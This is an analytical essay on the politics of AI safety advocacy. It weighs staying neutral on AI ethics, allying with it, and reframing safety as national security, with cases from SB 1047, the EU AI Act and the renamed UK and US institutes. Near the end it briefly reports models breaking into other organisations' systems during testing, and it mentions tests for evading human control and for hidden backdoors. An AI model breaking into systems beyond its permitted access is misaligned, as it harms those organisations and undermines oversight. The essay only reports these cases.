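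The contributor thought association with AI ethics was one of the most likely near-term routes to that outcome, and recommended that safety advocates stay neutral, neither acting as part of the same movement nor appearing to oppose AI ethics or compete with it for attention. To keep any single group from becoming the symbolic owner of the issue, advocates should seek signatures from across the parties for expert statements and give journalists of different leanings early access to new findings. The model was the protection of the ozone layer, which people treated as both a technical problem and a plain moral one.

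The contributor said they had no expertise in politicization and called these suggestions tentative. The advice is sensible, but its two halves conflict as soon as somebody asks a safety group for its position. A group that declines to support a bias rule will look much like an opponent to the people who want the rule.

### One cause only

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, posted on LessWrong, argues that AI safety advocates need more discipline about sticking to one cause. Its example is an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She testifies before Congress and raises money for a deflection institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may be correct, but people who see her spending time on it will start to wonder whether the asteroid is a real threat.

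The essay doesn't ask anyone to stay out of politics, which would be impossible for people who want governments to regulate computing power or sign treaties. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, the policies that the mission itself requires, from "hobby" politics, which covers everything else, such as the Middle East, immigration or housing. Hobby politics uses up credibility that the whole movement shares. The author proposes three rules:

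- Safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan. They should have no institutional opinions on other subjects and endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety.
- The more public a person's role in safety, the more that person should keep other causes private.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay's author uses climate change as a warning, since it became partisan despite its universal message. The author blames this on industries that spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the issue as left-wing, on solutions that resembled what the left already wanted, and on activists who also took up every other cause. By this account, the activists' lack of discipline was only one of several factors, and perhaps a small one compared with the industry spending. The author accepts this and concludes that support from both parties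 is unstable and needs constant work.

The essay's list of hobbies doesn't include AI ethics, and the distinction doesn't settle where AI ethics belongs. Unlike zoning, a bias audit is AI policy, but preventing extinction doesn't obviously require one. In the comments, the author leans towards leaving such work to others, reasoning that deepfakes and similar harms are nasty but won't end the world.

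Readers objected for several reasons. One thought the real mistake was the opposite one, that safety-minded people had been so averse to the left that they lacked its suspicion of the profit motive, and many went to work for the companies now racing to build AI. The author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam and so rejects the premise that it will be transformative, and that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028. The author also named Republicans who had shown concern about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis.

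Another reader brought up Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about dozens of subjects and still makes it clear that he takes climate change seriously. The author answered that each extra subject drives some people away, and that Stallman had damaged his own cause. A third reader thought the climate story was too simple, because supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly on climate action. This reader expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. If so, keeping quiet about bias and housing would protect the movement from a left-right split but not from the one this reader expected.

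Max Winga addresses individual experts in *You're an AI Expert Not an Influencer*. He works on public messaging at ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on superintelligence. Winga imagines an expert called Steve who posts against "the Worm", the subject of an invented controversy. When Steve later seeks a meeting with pro-Worm politicians, the AI industry can point to his post instead of answering what he says about extinction. It can also use the post against his colleagues. When another issue comes up, Winga advises experts to summarise the main positions fairly, explain where AI risk bears on them, and go no further.

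Winga also blames the content of some safety work. He says companies have put a lot of effort into stopping models from "saying bad words", which he thinks has almost nothing to do with making superintelligence safe. He is less convincing when he attributes the Pentagon's description of Anthropic as "woke" to experts straying into partisan politics. That dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use, and human control of weapons is very close to the core subject of AI safety. An expert who followed Winga's advice perfectly could still have been called "woke" for defending those limits.

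### Three degrees of separation in one bill

Advocates can separate safety from AI ethics and content moderation to different degrees. They can say nothing for or against other causes. They can separate institutionally, keeping the work in different organisations and bills. Or they can openly disavow the other cause, telling the public that they reject it or have nothing to do with it.

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican jointly introduce a bill on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Before release, developers would have to test their largest models for the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and evade human control. California's SB 1047 of 2024 was similarly narrow in its main provisions. The Nation (2024) reported that it covered only models larger and more expensive than the most powerful then in existence, and defined catastrophic harm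 as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. The Democratic sponsor of the imaginary bill now wants to require a bias audit using paired job applications as well. A safety organisation that helped draft the bill must decide how to respond.

If the organisation stays silent on the audit, its witnesses testify about weapons and take no position on the provision. It keeps the Democratic sponsor and does not antagonise civil rights groups. But silence does not change the bill's text, and the Democratic sponsor adds the audit. The Republican sponsor may then withdraw, leaving the organisation's name on a bill that opponents can call woke. Silence suits cases where nobody is about to add such a provision, and it is easy to reverse.

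A habit of silence about politics can also do harm. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that nonpartisan norms in effective altruism, which cover its forum, its prominent members' public statements and its funding, have left the community with a poor understanding of the US government. People take political problems less seriously when nobody discusses them, and research that depends on understanding the political situation doesn't get done. An organisation could avoid some of this by discussing politics freely in private, but that will be hard for a movement whose members do much of their thinking on public forums.

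Under institutional separation, the organisation asks the sponsor to put the audit in a companion bill with its own hearing and vote. A Republican can then support weapons testing and oppose the audit without contradiction. The split also makes technical sense, because discrimination in hiring often comes from smaller tools that a frontier-model bill wouldn't reach, and from the way employers use them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a discussion of SB 1047, praised the bill's focus on extreme risks even though it left algorithmic bias aside. But civil rights groups lose a reason to work for the testing bill, and they may suspect that the companion bill will be quietly dropped.

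Whether separating the testing bill from the audit is worthwhile depends on the vote count. Suppose a chamber has 52 Democrats and 48 Republicans, and a bill needs 60 votes. The testing bill alone would get 50 Democrats and 12 Republicans, and pass with 62 votes. Adding the audit would gain the other two Democrats but lose eight Republicans, so the combined bill would fail with 56. The testing bill would also fail, with 59 votes, if three of its Democratic supporters voted against it because it lacked the audit. If the chamber required only 51 votes, the bill would pass with or without the audit. The case for separation is strongest where the threshold is high and separation gains more Republicans than it loses Democrats.

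Even a bill that starts narrow can be hard to keep narrow. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the safety movement, recounts in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that a progressive nonprofit wanted a public computing cluster for academics and others, and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to merge its wish list into the bill. The actors' union also campaigned for the bill, though its first letter was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. When Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, some supporters talked of building a broader coalition next time. Ball, whom Alexander quotes, urged them not to form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He suggested even narrower bills that would handle audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately.

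Open disavowal goes further, with the organisation announcing that it opposes the audit and that testing for weapons has nothing to do with what it calls woke AI. The Republican sponsor can show the statement to doubtful colleagues, who have a reason to believe it because the organisation risked losing Democratic support by making it. The Democratic sponsor may drop the bill, and civil rights groups may testify against it. Some of the organisation's own staff may also object, in a field where AE Studio found far more progressives than conservatives. A public rejection is also harder to reverse than silence. AE Studio came fairly close to this position in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which set alignment apart from attempts to make AI woke.

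### Objections

Disavowal is itself a partisan signal. A group that says it isn't woke is using Republican vocabulary, which could make safety look right-wing to Democrats, just as other associations could make it look left-wing to Republicans. The backlash that Merkley and Stecula described over climate change could come from either party. An advocate of disavowal might answer that safety has enough Democratic goodwill to withstand this. That goodwill is best documented among researchers, though, not members of Congress. This objection makes disavowal a poor default, but it does little to weaken the case for staying silent on ethics and content moderation or for keeping safety in separate bills.

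Opponents may also call safety groups left-wing whatever those groups do. If Leicht is right about David Sacks's incentives, better behaviour by safety advocates wouldn't have stopped him from calling Anthropic left-wing. Defenders of separation can reply that they hope to persuade undecided senators rather than Sacks. A senator who asks whether the accusation is true will find it more believable if the group has just endorsed a bias audit. That seems right for legislators who check, but it is less clear for voters, because most of them won't.

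Some in the AI safety movement expect AI to become partisan as soon as enough voters care about it, whatever anyone in the field says. They would rather delay that moment and pass useful bills while few people are paying attention. This strategy would make speed more important than separating safety from ethics and content moderation, but it offers little guidance once AI is a prominent election issue.

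Safety and ethics are hardest to separate when a harm belongs to both fields. A government that uses AI to watch its critics commits an abuse that AI ethics researchers study, and may also be building the means for a lasting dictatorship, which some safety researchers count as a catastrophe. The two fields often need the same tools as well. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems, and relied on independent audits of AI companies. Outside auditors need access to a model whether they are checking it for racial bias or testing whether it would help someone make a pathogen. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an EA Forum post, reports signs that the two groups are converging, with ethicists taking up safety concerns and safety researchers paying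 more attention to social problems.

Advocates of an alliance build on this overlap, while advocates of separation see it mainly as a drafting problem that can sometimes be solved. A bill can give qualified auditors access to a model without mentioning bias or bioweapons, and leave later laws to specify what the auditors must look for. The sponsor who wanted the audit would have to accept a promise instead of a requirement, and the Republican would have to trust that the later law will face opposition.

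## The case for working with AI ethics

People who want AI safety and AI ethics to work together think that the main obstacle to any AI law is the industry that would have to obey it, and that advocates of separation have misjudged this. AI companies and their investors fight rules on both bias and catastrophe, and neither field has much chance of beating them alone.

People in both fields also want many of the same measures, including outside audits of AI companies, public reporting of serious incidents, and liability for the harm that AI causes. The left already has organisations that know how to campaign for such rules. Late in the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, the campaigning group Avaaz and its partners told negotiators that nearly 240,000 Europeans supported their demands, several times the number who signed the pause letter. Present harms, unlike those of a future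 superintelligence, also have victims who can testify at legislative hearings, such as a man whom police arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match.

### A common opponent

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, applied the argument to Washington. At the time, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and passed almost nothing, while technology lobbyists had recovered from the surprise of ChatGPT. Arnold and Toner thought the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" was helping the lobbyists. They pointed to a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy". Keeping the two fields apart won't win over such an opponent, though it might still persuade an undecided senator.

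Arnold and Toner argue that the political differences between AI ethicists and people worried about catastrophe could be an advantage in an alliance, because unlikely allies can have unusual influence in Washington. They observe that the ethicists' concerns echo those of the left, while many people worried about catastrophe are closer to tech libertarians or national security hawks.

Their proposals are mostly about finding out what AI systems do. They want more public money for the science of measuring AI, because current tests are so poorly standardised that a marketing team can pick whichever results look best. They also want independent auditors, whom the government could support by requiring certification for some of the systems it buys. A public body would track incidents, as already happens in aviation. That would document present harm and might also warn of later harm, because a fault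 in today's model may recur in a more powerful one.

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, a contributor to the EA Forum made the more radical argument that all the harms come from the power of a few companies to make decisions for everyone else without oversight. If AI is a "stochastic parrot", the companies' hype leads hospitals and police forces to rely on systems that don't work well. If AI is close to superintelligence, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, the contributor argued, people in both fields should want to slow the research, deflate the hype and subject the companies to public scrutiny. The available tools include competition law, copyright suits and control over computing power. The contributor noted that smaller and poorer coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade, and wanted this coalition to include people across the political spectrum.

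The argument is weak where it claims that power is the source of all the harms. Many alignment researchers think the danger is at least partly technical, because nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people. A publicly owned laboratory with excellent oversight would have the same problem. The contributor answered that nobody should build such systems, which will appeal to safety advocates who want a halt but much less to those who work at the laboratories.

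In the comments on the essay, one person objected that a broad coalition makes it harder to reason openly, since people may avoid saying things their allies would find strange. Another replied that this is probably true, but that allies also know things a small group doesn't.

### More than two camps

One reason to think cooperation is possible, according to Bristow and colleagues, is that the two camps are less distinct than they look. People within each field disagree about whether openly released models are dangerous, how soon AI could do most jobs, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Both the left and the right are divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. In September 2024, they took this as a sign that the dispute had not yet become fully partisan.

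Bristow and her colleagues worry that it could, drawing on research into "sorting", in which people's opinions on many questions line up with membership of one group. As sorting increases, each side finds the other easier to caricature, and fewer people can explain one side to the other. They therefore want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something. An alignment researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss concerns about bias, or an ethics researcher might admit that recent AI progress isn't all hype.

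Their other recommendations are more institutional. A single organisation can give separate teams responsibility for separate risks, so that nobody has to decide which matters more. Researchers can run joint projects and test disputed claims, for example by measuring whether AI systems make bioterrorism easier. Developers and governments can ask the public what it wants from AI.

Cooperation would require a concession, though. According to Bristow and her colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. A safety advocate may think this is true and still hesitate to say it, because J. D. Vance used much the same claim to dismiss the warnings.

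Bristow and her colleagues believe that only a minority opposes bridging the divide, but they give no count. They also withheld some references to avoid inflaming the dispute, so readers can't check several of the worst grievances.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers engage with each other's work. They assembled 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score each paper it could read in full on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 59 tried to bridge the fields, 32 rejected the other side's outlook, and 72 presented both sets of concerns without working through the disagreements. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the research team's own scores at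 first agreed only modestly with the model's, and agreement improved after the team had read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements. But the majority is so large that this is unlikely to change the finding that most researchers ignore the other field.

Indifference between the fields is easier to overcome than hatred, but it also means that few people work across them. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. If a few dozen researchers changed jobs or lost patience, much of the existing cooperation could disappear.

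### Häggström's appeal

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mainly on AI safety, expected researchers in AI ethics and AI safety to be equally hostile to each other. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he reports that demands for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper counts partly support this. Of the 32 confrontational papers they identified, 26 were from ethics, but those 26 made up only about 1.5% of the ethics papers.

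Häggström adds a third group, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that regulation will slow AI down. With three groups, any two could combine against the other, and he finds that people have proposed every pairing:

- Ethics and accelerationism, against safety. In a 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together that it doesn't.
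- Safety and accelerationism, against ethics. Some ethics researchers think this alliance already exists, because both groups come from the same futurist movements.
- Ethics and safety, against accelerationism. Häggström favours this one, because people in both fields want developers to be careful.

Häggström also thinks safety advocates, many of whom have appealed to longtermism, should change how they argue. He still accepts longtermist reasoning but now considers it a poor way to persuade ethics researchers, who may conclude from it that the problem isn't urgent. He would rather tell them that they and their families could die within years. He cites early studies as evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms.

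Parts of Häggström's essay seem unlikely to persuade the AI ethicists he is trying to win over. He considers their arguments against taking existential risk seriously so weak that he looks for psychological explanations for them. One is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with the idea of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculation, but an ethics researcher could reasonably be insulted by it.

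### Why some ethics researchers refuse

Some ethics researchers reject the alliance because they think the safety field studies something imaginary. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", objected to journalists who described a "schism" between the fields. She called that framing "ahistorical" and contrasted "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue" with "actual harms being done in the name of 'AI' now". Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, calling existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

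Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to the term "AI" itself, arguing that it doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies that exists now or will soon. By that reasoning, a joint campaign against the dangers of "AI" would accept the industry's description of its products.

Others object to the people involved in AI safety. In the same 2023 post, Bender suggested that wealthy people fixate on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Some ethics researchers also say that safety advocates have helped recruit for the companies responsible for present harms.

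Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the safety field to a group of futurist movements that they connect with eugenics. Torres expects safety advocates to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment, and regards superintelligence as a Western, colonial project. When an interviewer asked about the way forward, Torres spoke of "pointing the finger at who the responsible parties are". Häggström considers this defeatist, but he admits that Torres has some evidence, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about extinction and went on racing.

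These reasons affect an alliance differently. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still sign a petition for audits alongside someone who fears it, but anyone who expects safety advocates to change sides has good reason not to share an organisation or a strategy with them.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a useful test, because organisations that had just quarrelled in public asked for the same change to it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. General-purpose models have no single use, and the draft effectively exempted their developers from several requirements, as the Mozilla Foundation explained. National governments agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover these models, according to AlgorithmWatch, a German group that monitors automated decisions,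 but the details remained open.

In April 2023, about two weeks after DAIR condemned the pause letter, Gebru and her colleague Alex Hanna joined researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere in publishing *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023). More than 50 people and organisations signed it. They wanted the law to apply from the moment a company starts developing a model, and to hold the company responsible for its data and design choices, according to Open Future's summary, *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023). They also said developers shouldn't be able to escape liability with a standard disclaimer, as NBC Washington reported in *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*.

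The Future of Life Institute (2023), the organisation behind the pause letter, wanted much the same. In July it backed the European Parliament's version of the Act, which gave most responsibility to the builders of general-purpose systems because they had the money and knowledge to comply. Like AI Now and its partners, it warned against writing the law around chatbots. AI Now and its partners wanted the law to cover the full range of general-purpose technology, while the Institute was thinking of systems that could create dangerous chemicals or plan far ahead.

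Bristow and her colleagues list open letters on this subject as examples of broad collaboration, but these two groups' demands look more like parallel lobbying than a joint campaign.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the next year. It requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include chemical weapons and loss of control as well as discrimination and disinformation.

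Avaaz and its partner rights groups asked for a compulsory assessment of the effect on fundamental rights for every high-risk use, public or private. But the final Act requires one mainly from public bodies and companies that provide public services.

It is unclear whether either campaign deserves much of the credit. National governments had taken up the issue before either group published its demands, and the success of ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft obvious. The European case shows that legislators can address discrimination and loss of control in the same law even if the two sets of advocates don't get along, but it doesn't show whether an alliance would cost Republican votes.

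### What they agree on, and whether that is enough

The table sorts the main proposals by who supports them. "Mainly" means most of the demand comes from one field, though people in the other may not object. Arnold and Toner based their list on research and conversations with advocates, not on a survey, so "both" describes a broad tendency.

| Measure | Who supports it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of AI companies | Both | Arnold and Toner |
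| Public tracking of AI incidents | Both | Arnold and Toner |
| Disclosure of training data and internal test results | Both | Arnold and Toner |
| Developer liability for harm | Both, in broad terms | Arnold and Toner; NBC Washington |
| Legal duties for developers of general-purpose models | Both | AI Now Institute; Future of Life Institute |
| Compulsory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights | Mainly ethics | Avaaz |
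| Rules for systems that can act or plan far ahead | Mainly safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Slowing the development of more capable AI | Mainly safety | Häggström |
| Open release of powerful models | Conflict: misuse against concentrated control | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh; Mozilla Foundation |
| Money and attention for existential risk | Conflict: each field's share | Bristow and colleagues; Häggström |

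Whistleblower protection probably belongs among the shared measures, although Arnold and Toner leave it out. People in both fields have left AI companies after disputes over risk, and Bristow and her colleagues report that some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising concerns.

Agreement in principle doesn't always lead to joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers aimed at bridging the two fields discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics.

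The conflict over open models is the hardest to avoid, because a legislator may have to choose a side. Many safety researchers worry that anyone could misuse a powerful model once its developer has released it. Many ethics researchers worry more about leaving control with a few companies. The Mozilla Foundation wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models but warned that some proposals would discourage open releases. Legislators compromised by exempting open models from some documentation duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

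Two groups can advance a policy they agree on even when each doubts the other's motives. Political theorists call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a rule but not necessarily on the reasons for it. The groups can lobby for the same clause separately, without ever meeting, as happened in Brussels.

Trust matters more once opponents start to bargain. In the imaginary vote on testing frontier models, the bill passed on its own but failed with a bias audit added. Suppose a civil rights group has spent a year campaigning for the combined bill, and the AI industry then offers to stop opposing the weapons tests if the sponsors drop the audit. The safety organisation would have a strong reason to accept. The civil rights group can foresee this, and will hold back unless the two have agreed beforehand which provisions neither will trade away. Even then, the safety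 organisation would have to keep its promise when breaking it would get the bill passed.

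## The case for presenting safety as security

A safety organisation that has kept a bias audit out of its testing bill still has to tell a Republican senator why the tests matter. Advocates of security reframing would say that foreign spies, terrorists and criminals could turn a powerful AI model against Americans, so the government should learn what the model can do before they get hold of it. This argument is easier to win support for because the senator can accept it without having an opinion on AI ethics or believing that an AI system might one day escape human control. But the senator may then never hear about loss of control, the danger that worries many safety researchers most.

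### What the new word changes

The sponsors of the imaginary bill on frontier models could rename it from the AI Safety Testing Act to the AI Security Testing Act without changing its tests. The new title would probably change the politics around the tests, but an evaluator would still ask a model to find a flaw in a bank's software and write a program that exploits it, and would score the answer the same way.

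Presenting AI safety as security treats an enemy who might misuse or steal the model as the source of danger, rather than the company that built it. The company then looks less like a carmaker whose brakes may fail and more like a defence contractor with secrets to protect. Legislators who dislike regulating business will be more comfortable with this view.

The bill may also go to a different committee, which will want to hear from retired generals or cyber officials before computer scientists. Defence and intelligence agencies gain a claim to run the tests because they have classified knowledge of weapons that civilian testers lack.

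Presenting AI safety as security excludes bias audits almost automatically, because a hiring program that marks down black applicants involves no attacker. This suits people who want to keep safety separate from AI ethics, as sponsors don't have to criticise AI ethics. But some catastrophic risks have no attacker either, and this framing can exclude them for the same reason.

### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

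AE Studio, the company that surveyed alignment researchers, made an early version of this case in a November 2024 post, after Trump won the presidential election. The company had spent months testing the ideas with Republican policymakers in case he won.

Its opening argument was more about conservatism than defence. The reasoning was that conservatives want to preserve what earlier generations built, and an AI that took power from humanity would end all of it, so preventing this is conservative "in the most fundamental sense". The company held up Herman Kahn as an example of how to take a strange danger seriously. Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, insisted on thinking through nuclear war in the 1950s, when most people refused to.

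AE Studio then argued that an advanced AI nobody could control would threaten American sovereignty as much as one built in China, so building advanced AI first is worth little unless it stays under American control. It assured readers that the conservative case would not require slowing AI progress or stopping companies from releasing their models openly. AE Studio wanted money for research, ideally through a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

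The company reported a warm reception from senior congressional staff, think-tank researchers and people connected with the House AI task force. It said many became alarmed once they understood how little developers know about what goes on inside their models. Stories of weak security at AI companies and of Chinese theft made the problem feel urgent, and some listeners then proposed solutions themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute.

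All of this comes from the advocates themselves. AE Studio gave no names, did not say how many meetings it held, and cited no bill or vote that resulted from them. People who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the subject than people who decline. The company also had a financial interest, because it does the kind of neglected alignment research that it wanted the government to fund. It disclosed this in a footnote and said it had hesitated to ask until others urged it to be more direct.

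One reader asked how many ordinary conservatives AE Studio had talked to, and pointed out that the post never mentioned Christianity. The company replied that it was trying to persuade policymakers in Washington, not the median conservative. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the reports useless as evidence about Republican voters. AE Studio also attributed much of its success to approaching policymakers as fellow conservatives, and it advised others against feigning allegiance. If that is right, progressive researchers may gain little by borrowing the vocabulary.

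### Does alignment make AI more competitive?

A Republican who worries about China may object that safety work slows American companies down. The "alignment tax" is researchers' term for the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Soon after Vance's speech in Paris, AE Studio argued in the essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that this tax can be negative, meaning that aligning a model can also make it more capable.

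The military part of the case is an analogy with the F-16. A group called the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile plane when American commanders preferred heavier and better armed ones. Commanders thought the idea naive, but the F-16 beat heavier planes in aerial combat, and air forces around the world bought it without caring about the theory behind it. The story shows that a constraint can turn out to be an advantage, but it doesn't show whether alignment is that sort of constraint.

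Reinforcement learning from human feedback is better evidence. Alignment researchers developed it to make models behave better, and every major AI company now uses some version of it because it makes chatbots far more useful. AE Studio added ten recent papers as evidence. In one, researchers at Meta trained a small model to criticise other models' answers, and evaluators preferred its criticism to that of much larger models. In another, a team used only about 50,000 examples to train models to find the faults in wrong solutions to maths problems, and these models matched others trained on far more data.

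AE Studio chose the ten papers itself, and a few of them fit the argument badly. One is about limiting the damage that this kind of training does to a model's other abilities. The researchers averaged the model's internal settings from before and after training, which preserved most of those abilities. That makes the tax smaller, but it also means the tax exists. Another paper describes generating many candidate plans, recombining them and refining the best, which most people would call capabilities research. If "alignment" covers that too, the claim that alignment improves capability becomes true almost by definition.

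The company admits that not every safety technique will pay for itself, and says only that people should stop assuming none will. That claim is well supported. But companies will adopt profitable techniques without any help from Congress. Political support matters for the measures that don't pay for themselves, such as delaying a release for months of testing or abandoning a model that fails. And a model that has improved at maths, where people can check the answer, may still behave badly on work that nobody can check.

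AE Studio's policy proposals avoid most of these drawbacks. It suggested that the government offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods, without penalising the rest. It also wanted AI agents to do alignment research in bulk, reasoning that the work would be worthwhile even if only 1% of the output was useful. Its only real requirement was that computing centres on federal land reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research.

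Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended federal research on how to understand and control AI models, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems that behave unpredictably. This reasoning is close to AE Studio's, but nothing connects the recommendation to the company's meetings, and defence researchers had been making the same point for years.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

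Two governments have since renamed their AI safety institutes and given them security mandates. The outcomes for the institutes are better evidence than comments made in meetings.

Britain was the first to shift from safety to security, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's Paris speech. Fortune (2025) described his announcement as strongly echoing Vance. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, work with the defence ministry's scientists, and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

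Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better described the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a prize scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. "Always" was a slight overstatement, because when the previous government set up the institute in November 2023, it planned to test models for biased outputs as part of a wider programme on their effects on society. Kyle's division of work within his department is roughly similar to the companion bill's approach to legislation.

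People who cared about that work weren't reassured. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The institute has been well funded since. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, which makes it the best-funded body of its kind in the world. These sums cover different periods, so they don't give a growth rate, but the institute didn't shrink. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

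The British institute also kept supporting alignment research after "security" replaced "safety" in its name. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, with contributions from foreign governments, charities and companies.

The name probably deserves very little of the credit for this. AFP connected the October money to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language. A government with a Safety Institute would have had the same reasons to pay. Industry also wanted the money spent, and the trade association techUK had asked for it in its budget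 submission, according to its *Budget Bytes*.

The British case is also a poor guide to how American conservatives would respond. Kyle belonged to a Labour government with a large majority and needed no votes from the right. By the autumn of 2026, ministers weren't avoiding the word "safety". In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised to protect the country from "hostile threats", but its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the same occasion that Britain would lead the world in "AI safety and security".

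### The American institute, renamed twice

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of its mandate concerned security. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors, assess how the United States compared with foreign competitors, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

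Replacing the word "safety" with "security" may not end suspicion. Lutnick himself complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which is the same charge usually made against safety.

The institute's research contracts had already dropped fairness that March, and the new mandate mentioned neither fairness nor loss of control, but it kept testing for dangerous capabilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took this as proof that the core mission had support from both parties. The centre's funding did not change with its name. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years.

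The testing itself went well for about a year. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed, and the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

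The published work changed in emphasis. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly reported on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The renamed centre's best-known early report, in September 2025, was on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them less capable and easier to hijack than American ones.

The centre then lost influence, just as the White House began to take AI more seriously as a security matter. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried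 out a new executive order on AI security. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times), the order was a victory for officials who wanted security to count for more in judging models. A national security memo from the same week had a section on AI threats that left the centre out.

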